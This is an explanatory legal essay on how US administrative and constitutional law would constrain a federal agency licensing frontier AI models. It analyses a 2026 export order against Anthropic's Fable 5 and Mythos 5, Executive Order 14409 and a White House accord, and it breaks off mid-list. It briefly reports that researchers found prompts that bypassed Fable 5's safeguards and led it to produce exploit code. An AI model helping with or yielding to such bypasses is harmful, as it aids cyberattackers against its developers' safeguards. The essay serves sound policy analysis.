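# Constitutional limits on designing a US federal agency to license frontier AI

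## What a licensing agency would decide and the constitutional rules that bind it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and bills in Congress usually define it by the computing power used to train it. A federal licensing agency would examine each frontier model before release and could refuse permission. As of December 2026, the United States has no such agency, but it has long licensed drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on all three as patterns for AI. A law creating an AI licensing agency would have to fit a body of administrative law that the Supreme Court has remade since 2010, the starting date given in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law* (Wildermuth, 2026).

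The question became practical in 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an export order against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), describes a voluntary framework under which developers may share a model with the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. On July 23 House members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The Senate already had a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Also in July, the White House was reviewing a plan for a regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees securities brokers, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The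 U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026).

### Registration, evaluation, licensing and shutdown

A hypothetical developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), three times the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, in the Senate bill. The developer wants to release the model, but government testers find that it gives real help to people planning cyberattacks. What happens next depends on which power Congress has given the government.

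Registration only requires a developer to identify itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would file a statement of its name, offices, owners and contacts, and pay a fee. Operating a frontier model without a current statement would cost $10,000 a day. No official would evaluate the model, and the bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce, who would receive the statement, no ground for rejecting a complete one. The developer in the example would file the statement, pay the fee and release its model.

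Evaluation is testing for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues describe how a company now decides whether to grant access for evaluation, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The June executive order keeps to that pattern. It contains a clause, quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

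A law can also require evaluation without making release depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor that the government licenses. The auditor would report at least every six months and recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about them. The model itself would not need a license, and a bad report would not by itself stop a release.

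Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until an official approves it. Mark and Scher call this approval regulation, in which companies must demonstrate safety before they may market a product. They consider three points at which a government could require permission: training, publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and access through a developer's online interface. Delay matters a great deal because a model stays off the market while the agency decides, just as it would after a denial. The Senate bill comes close to this design. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would forbid deployment unless the developer complied with a federal testing program, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. However, a requirement to take part in tests does not by itself require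 developers to pass them.

A shutdown power leaves the developer free to release a model and lets the government intervene later. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or switch off a system after a "covered incident", such as unintended conduct by the system that kills ten people, or interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could suspend a model's development as well as its use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order at any hearing the developer requested. A shutdown power therefore requires an official to act and then defend the action, whereas a license requires the developer to persuade an official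 before release.

Under registration or evaluation alone, the developer in the example can release its model whatever the government thinks of the test results. Only licensing and shutdown make release, or continued use, depend on a government decision. Most of the constitutional rules apply to officials who can bind other people, so they matter far more for these two powers. However, a voluntary test becomes a license once a statute requires developers to pass it before release. Under the FINRA-style proposal, participation would similarly start as voluntary and later become a condition of deployment in the United States.

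### How an agency gets power, uses it and answers to courts

A federal agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. Mark and Scher point out that the founding statute of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, lets the agency write technical standards and encourage voluntary commitments but not punish anyone who ignores them. For the same reason, CAISI, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, can test a model only if its developer agrees, and it cannot refuse a release. A draft bill from Rep. Obernolte's office would formally establish CAISI by statute.

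A President can use an executive order to direct how agencies use their existing powers, but not to give them new ones. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing national defense supplies. Mark and Scher consider the law a poor basis for keeping a model off the market because its purpose is to increase supply.

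An agency can issue rules, which bind everyone in a class ("no model above 10^26 operations without these tests"), or orders, which decide one case ("this model may not be released"). The process that leads to an order is called adjudication. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs both rules and orders, and it treats granting or refusing a license as adjudication.

Making a rule is slow. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and publishes a final text. By Mark and Scher's figures, a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review before publication, 30 to 60 days open for comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time the agency spends drafting the rule and answering comments. The APA has exceptions for military and foreign affairs and for "good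 cause", and Congress can set deadlines or waive steps. Agencies may also develop policy case by case, which the Supreme Court accepted in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). An agency regulating models that change every few months would have a strong reason to use that approach.

Adjudication is more flexible. The APA requires a trial-like hearing, usually before an administrative law judge, only when another statute calls for a decision on a formal record. In other cases the agency can largely design its own procedure, but it must give reasons and decide license applications within a reasonable time.

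A party harmed by a final decision can sue, and a judge will set the decision aside if the agency exceeded its statute, violated the Constitution, skipped a required procedure or acted in a way that was "arbitrary and capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that ran against its own evidence. The judge does not rerun the agency's tests. When the agency loses, the court usually sends the matter back for a new decision, so a developer that wins its case does not usually get a license from the court.

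### The limits on the power

Article II of the Constitution places two limits on the officials who hold power. The Appointments Clause requires the President to nominate principal officers and the Senate to confirm them, while Congress may let a department head appoint inferior officers. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed as inferior officers could not issue rulings that no superior could overturn. As Wildermuth recounts, the Court kept the patent tribunal and gave the head of the patent office, a Senate-confirmed official, power to review its decisions.

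Article II also vests the executive power in the President, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) the Court read it to let the President dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling probably applies to other commissions that regulate private parties.

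Article I gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may leave choices to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, a phrase from *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935. *The Existential Challenge to the Administrative State* (Emerson 2025) reports that the Court rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), with three justices dissenting.

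Congress faces stricter limits when it delegates power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court objected to a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It accepted a private administrator in *Consumers' Research* because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions.

The next two limits concern how judges read the statute an agency relies on. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show clear authorization from Congress. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approval regulation for AI would trigger the doctrine, and conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. Even on smaller questions, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference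 to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If a licensing law covered "deployment" without defining it, a judge would decide whether use by the developer's own staff counted.

The remaining constitutional limits come from individual rights. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury trial in traditional civil suits, and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to fine a man for fraud. The ruling bears more on fines for breaking a license rule than on license denials.

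The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. Mark and Scher, who analyze the question under the Fourteenth Amendment's parallel limit on the states, expect due process to pose little difficulty. They still advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

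The First Amendment protects speech, and a requirement to get permission before speaking is a "prior restraint", which courts distrust. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship systems to provide a quick decision and access to a judge, and to put the burden of proof on the censor. The Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

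### Four questions about a refusal

Suppose now that Congress has created a license, and that the developer with the 3 × 10^26 model applies for one. The tests find the help to cyberattackers, and the government sends a letter refusing permission. The developer's lawyers would want to know four things:

1. Who signed the refusal?
2. What law gave the power to refuse?
3. What standard did the government apply?
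4. Who can review the decision?

A licensing decision might be signed by a Cabinet secretary, the director of an office such as CAISI, the chair of a commission or the head of a private body. The Senate confirms the secretary but may not have confirmed the office director, and the head of the private body may not be a federal official. The FRONTIER Act would have an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce write the rules and license the auditors, but would reserve emergency orders for the Secretary. A refusal signed by the President would raise a different problem, because the APA allows suits against agencies but not against the President.

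The government's power could come from a new statute that names frontier models, an older one on exports or defense supplies, or no statute at all, if the developer has merely held back a model at the government's request. The older the law and the less it has to do with AI, the more the major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright* help the developer.

The same test results can lead to different licensing decisions under different standards. The FRONTIER Act has auditors assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A very useful model that also helps cyberattackers might meet that standard but be barred by a flat prohibition on the capability. The agency would also have to apply its standard consistently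 across developers, or risk having a court set aside its decisions as "arbitrary and capricious."

Review can happen inside the executive branch, in court or in both. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order and 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request, which would count as denied after five days without an answer. The FRONTIER Act would instead offer an expedited hearing within the department, followed by review in a federal trial court and then the appeals court. Outsiders would find it harder to challenge a decision to approve a model. A rival company or safety group would first have to show that the model's release injured it in some concrete way, because Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes.

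## The Commerce Department's export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and Anthropic took them offline worldwide. A licensing agency could do much the same to the developer in the example. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the department relied on a 2018 statute about exports.

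### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and the government learned of the researchers' report.

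At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. The regulations let BIS privately notify a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction, without first publishing a rule or taking comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes regular use of such letters to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

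The letter to Anthropic required a license for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to any "foreign person". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the term covers companies incorporated abroad as well as people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a license even to give its own foreign employees access. Breaking the export rules can carry a prison sentence of up to twenty years, according to Business Law Today (2026).

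As written, the letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans. But the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor flaws. It later tested eight other models, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open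 letter calling the threat overstated.

Whether Anthropic's evidence should have mattered depends on the standard, and the government had not published one. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that results from other models are close to a complete defense if officials ask how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, but irrelevant if the presence of a dangerous capability is enough. Hoefer sees a serious case for the second, broader standard, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread.

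On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also committed to address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

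In the same letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out. The firm represented a company that had sued over the order, but its description matches the Bureau's later statements about its own powers. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the Bureau has the means to restrict a model whose developer stays out of the June executive order's voluntary process, S&P Global (2026) reports.

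### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directs the Secretary to place "appropriate controls" on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and allows interim controls, such as telling one person that an export requires a license. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a regulation under that Act. It lets the Bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

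Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation deals with particular countries, but a worldwide license requirement also covers a Canadian programmer or a British government researcher. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the Bureau a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a license for every foreign person.

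The statute's interim controls apply only to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. Kessler testified that no interagency review preceded the letter and that none was required. That may be correct for "is informed" letters in general, but it is a weaker answer for one that relies on section 4817. Commerce could reply that it asked the public in 2018 about controlling a list of emerging technologies that included AI, but asking for comments on a broad category is not the same as identifying a particular kind of model as essential to national security.

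### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

A bigger problem is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Suppose a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. The request goes to a server, where the model produces an answer, and the text returns to Toronto. The engineer needs a license only if some part of that exchange is an export of a controlled item.

Under export law, a company exports an item when it sends the item out of the country. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The deemed-export rule matters if the Canadian engineer is working in Chicago, because nothing then crosses a border.

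The model's weights are the easiest case. Under the statute, technology includes information necessary for the development, production or use of a product or software, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model independently. Giving a foreign employee the file is therefore probably a release. Customers, however, never receive the weights or see the model's architecture or source code. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes the difficulty as the difference between access to a capability and possession of a technology.

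The Bureau's earlier positions favor Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export of that software. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought the Bureau lacked it.

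Commerce would likely point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. Commerce would argue that if enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, selling answers amounts to releasing the model.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a single answer a release either. The comparison is good but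 incomplete, because the exclusion covers only foreign persons inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export.

Commerce could instead argue that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers outputs that would help someone build or use regulated tools for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It is the government's best theory, but it supports a narrower order. Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous outputs from the rest. The June letter also named the models without identifying any controlled outputs.

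### How *Loper Bright* changes the argument

Before 2024, Commerce might have won by showing that its reading was reasonable, because *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Agencies used to receive this deference on words like "release."

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, a dispute about herring fishing. A federal fisheries agency had read a 1976 law as letting it charge boat owners for the observers they had to carry, and the lower courts had upheld the charge. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a six-justice majority, relied on the APA, which directs a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". In his view, even an ambiguous statute has a best reading that judges must find, so ambiguity alone does not let the agency choose the meaning.

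An agency's interpretation can still persuade a judge. The Court kept the approach of *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), under which the weight of an agency's view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. An interpretation issued around the time Congress passed the law and unchanged since may be especially useful. The 2016 rule and the advisory opinions would therefore probably carry more weight than the June letter, which departed from them without explanation.

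The majority also recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion. Congress may direct the agency to define a term, fill in the details of a program, or regulate under a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge must respect that choice, but still decides where the discretion ends and whether the agency used reasoned decision-making within it.

That part of *Loper Bright* is the most useful to Commerce. Section 4817 allows "appropriate" controls, so a judge should leave the Secretary room to decide whether a given technology needs a license for all countries or only a few. But a judge would independently interpret what counts as technology or as an export, because Congress defined both terms. The definition of an export includes the "release or transfer" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States.

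Commerce could also seek deference to its reading of its own regulations, which contain the detailed rules on release. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court kept a limited form of deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous regulation, and *Loper Bright* did not overrule that decision. The reading must reflect the agency's considered judgment, and courts rarely defer to a new reading that takes regulated companies by surprise. A private letter that contradicts published guidance and allows about 90 minutes to comply is unlikely to qualify.

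### The major questions doctrine

*Loper Bright* concerns who interprets a statute. The major questions doctrine concerns how clear the statute must be.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against an Environmental Protection Agency rule that would have pushed the power industry from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The agency had relied on its authority to set the "best system of emission reduction" for existing power plants, but earlier rules had mostly required cleaner equipment at each plant. Chief Justice Roberts pointed to the size of the claimed power, the rarely used provision behind it and Congress's repeated refusal to enact a similar program.

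*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) applied the doctrine to an emergency law. A 2003 statute let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student aid rules during a national emergency, and the Secretary invoked it during the Covid-19 pandemic to cancel about $430 billion in debt. The same six justices held that the statute allowed modest adjustments, not a program of that scale. Broad emergency language therefore does not always provide the clear authorization the doctrine requires.

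The most recent decision is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, from February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President act against foreign threats after declaring an emergency. The law allows the President to "regulate" or "prohibit" certain imports but does not specifically mention tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Six justices held that IEEPA did not authorize the tariffs.

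The justices in the majority in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* gave different reasons for the result. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion speaks for the Court except in Parts II-A-2 and III (Barnett and Blackman 2026). Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Part II-A-2, which discusses the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, declined to join it because she thought the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation were enough (Fed Circuit Blog 2026). Therefore, only the narrower holding on the meaning of IEEPA binds lower courts as a majority opinion.

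The three-justice part contains the statements that would most help an AI developer. Reason (2026) reports that Roberts wrote that "[t]here is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes," and that the doctrine applied to tariffs even though they involve foreign affairs. A trial judge may find those statements persuasive but does not have to follow them.

The June order resembles the power-plant rule in several ways. Commerce used a provision it had never before applied to a commercial AI model, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce acted while a bill on remote access was still before Congress. The order's legal theory would also reach well beyond Anthropic, because a power to license every foreign user of a hosted model looks much like a power to license foreign use of cloud software generally.

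The government could reply that the letter affected two products for 18 days, a small effect compared with that of a national energy program or $430 billion in loans. This would be a fair defense of a single letter, but it would be much harder to make if the Bureau required a license for every new model above a computing threshold.

### National security as an answer

The government's strongest reply to the major questions argument comes from Justice Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where he observed that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. Courts demand clear authorization because Congress does not usually hide large powers in vague language, but Kavanaugh argued that in security matters Congress usually does mean to give the President broad and flexible authority. No other justice's vote depends on this opinion,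 and Kavanaugh dissented in *Learning Resources*.

*Learning Resources* left open whether the major questions doctrine has a security exception. Only three justices rejected one, in a case about tariffs. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not rely on the doctrine, and Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh would have upheld the tariffs. The government could also argue that export controls are different, because a tariff is a tax and the Constitution gives taxation to Congress, whereas keeping dangerous technology from foreign intelligence services is a traditional purpose of export control.

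The text of the Export Control Reform Act also helps the government. Congress wrote it to cover new technologies it could not list in advance, and allowed the Secretary to begin with a private notice. A judge who accepts Kavanaugh's view would not require the Act to mention AI models by name. But under *Loper Bright*, that judge would still have to find the best reading of "release", even while deferring broadly to the government on the danger.

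Courts have recently split on security claims against Anthropic. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models. Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in August 2026, writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). However, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

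### Building a license on an older statute

An administration that wanted to license AI generally without a new act of Congress would have three obvious statutes to use. Export law is the closest fit because it already provides for license applications, conditions and penalties. The case for using it to control model weights is fairly strong. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of some weights, and although the Trump administration abandoned the rule, a future administration could revive the idea through normal rulemaking.

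An export license can regulate what goes abroad or to foreign persons, but it cannot stop a company from selling a model to Americans. The June order became a nationwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified nationality at sign-up could refuse foreign customers and keep selling the model to Americans, even if testers had found it dangerous. The regulations also exclude published software that is already widely available, so a licensing system based on them could control a closely guarded model such as Fable 5 more easily than one whose weights anyone can download.

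The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies to many transactions in which a foreign person has an interest, and the Treasury Department already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. A ban on foreign access would also fit the statute's text better than tariffs did, because the text includes the word "prohibit". But the President must declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A flaw in an American company's model is not obviously such a threat, although hostile use of the model from abroad might be. The law also exempts "informational materials", which leads to free-speech arguments. IEEPA would be an even weaker basis for keeping a model from American users.

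The Defense Production Act has the broadest wording of the three. It authorizes the President to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as necessary for national defense, and a government lawyer could argue that withholding a model is a form of allocation. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense. Developers can serve a trained model to more customers by adding computing power, so the model is not scarce in the ordinary sense. For this reason, and because the Act is meant to increase supply, it is the least promising of the three as a basis for a release license, and a judge could probably reject one without relying on the major questions doctrine.

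### Challenging an export order in court

A developer with good arguments about "release" may struggle to get a court to rule on them. 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from the main APA provisions on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review. Commerce can therefore issue export rules without the usual comment period, and a developer cannot use the APA to argue that an order was arbitrary or poorly explained. This is a serious loss in a case like Anthropic's, where the dispute was largely about technical evidence.

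The exemption also complicates the use of *Loper Bright*, because the Court based that decision on the APA's instructions to reviewing judges, and the government could argue that those instructions do not apply to an export order. That argument would be weaker in a criminal prosecution or a suit to collect a penalty, where a court has to decide what the law forbids before it can punish anyone, but few companies would break the order to test the argument there.

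A developer can still claim that the agency acted "ultra vires", or wholly outside its powers, but courts have made such claims very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese-owned textile company challenged its place on a Commerce Department trade blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the export statute ruled out the company's APA claim, and that an ultra vires claim requires a clear violation of a specific command. The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of such claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). A developer would have to show that the statute plainly forbids treating access as an export, not merely that another reading is better.

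Constitutional claims survive more easily, because courts do not assume that Congress meant to block them. The most useful precedent may be *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The same appeals court held that due process entitled the company to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, even though the order rested on national security. Anthropic could have made a similar argument. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. A win on this ground would require Commerce to follow a fairer procedure, but Commerce could then issue the same order again.

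Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued over the export order on June 23. It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington. Anthropic itself did not sue. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's software team included Canadians working from Canada, who could not do their jobs without the model. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

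Legion claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA, and also raised the exemption for informational materials, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to stop enforcement.

The exemption in section 4821 would have been an obstacle to the APA claim, and possibly to the request to vacate the order, because courts usually trace that remedy to the APA. The alternative was an injunction, but *Federal Administrative Law* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court limited injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) to what the plaintiffs need for complete relief. Legion might therefore have won access only for its own staff, while the order stayed in place for everyone else. The government could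 also have argued that Anthropic, not the order, had cut off Legion's American employees.

No judge decided these questions. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed on July 31 in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion might have tried to continue the case under *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the government cannot end a lawsuit by stopping the disputed conduct unless it shows that the conduct is not reasonably likely to resume. Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing the license. But Legion was a small company whose product was working again, so it had little commercial reason to continue.

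## Release approval by White House request

On June 26, 2026, the day Lutnick partly lifted the export order on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only a request, whereas in Anthropic's case Commerce had cited a statute and sent a letter, and lawyers could argue about both.

### Executive Order 14409

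The request came 24 days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had planned to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked developers for 90 days of access to new models before release, while the final order asks for 30. The Commerce Department had already announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

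The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process. The process measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how officials scored its model. Because the definition considers only hacking ability, it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

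The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. These provisions cover the period before the partners get the model and contain nothing about holding back a public release afterward.

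Section 3(c), the clause denying any mandatory license, has less legal force than it seems to. It provides that nothing in "this section" authorizes a licensing requirement, so an agency keeps any licensing power it has under another law. Commerce could therefore impose an export license on Anthropic ten days later without violating the order. A developer could not sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no enforceable rights under section 5(c). If officials claimed that a developer had to wait for approval, however, the clause would prevent them from relying on the order as the source of that power.

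### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, collects the public statements about GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At their request, it began with a limited preview for partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

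The government had thus asked for something the order does not describe. The 30-day window comes before trusted partners receive a model, but OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6 while the public had to wait. The wait lasted twelve days, and nobody published a standard for ending it.

In early August, companies at a White House meeting agreed to the finished framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it, and that the public and much of the industry do not know which models it covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. The text was still unpublished on October 13. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier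 models before release.

Secrecy also creates a legal problem for the government. Federal law requires agencies to publish generally applicable rules, and an agency may not use an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of its terms. The companies at the August meeting had notice, but a smaller laboratory might not. The government would answer that a voluntary framework is not a rule, but that defense works only if nobody faces consequences for ignoring the framework.

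### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is a single page of text with a page of signatures. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

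- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into outside systems;
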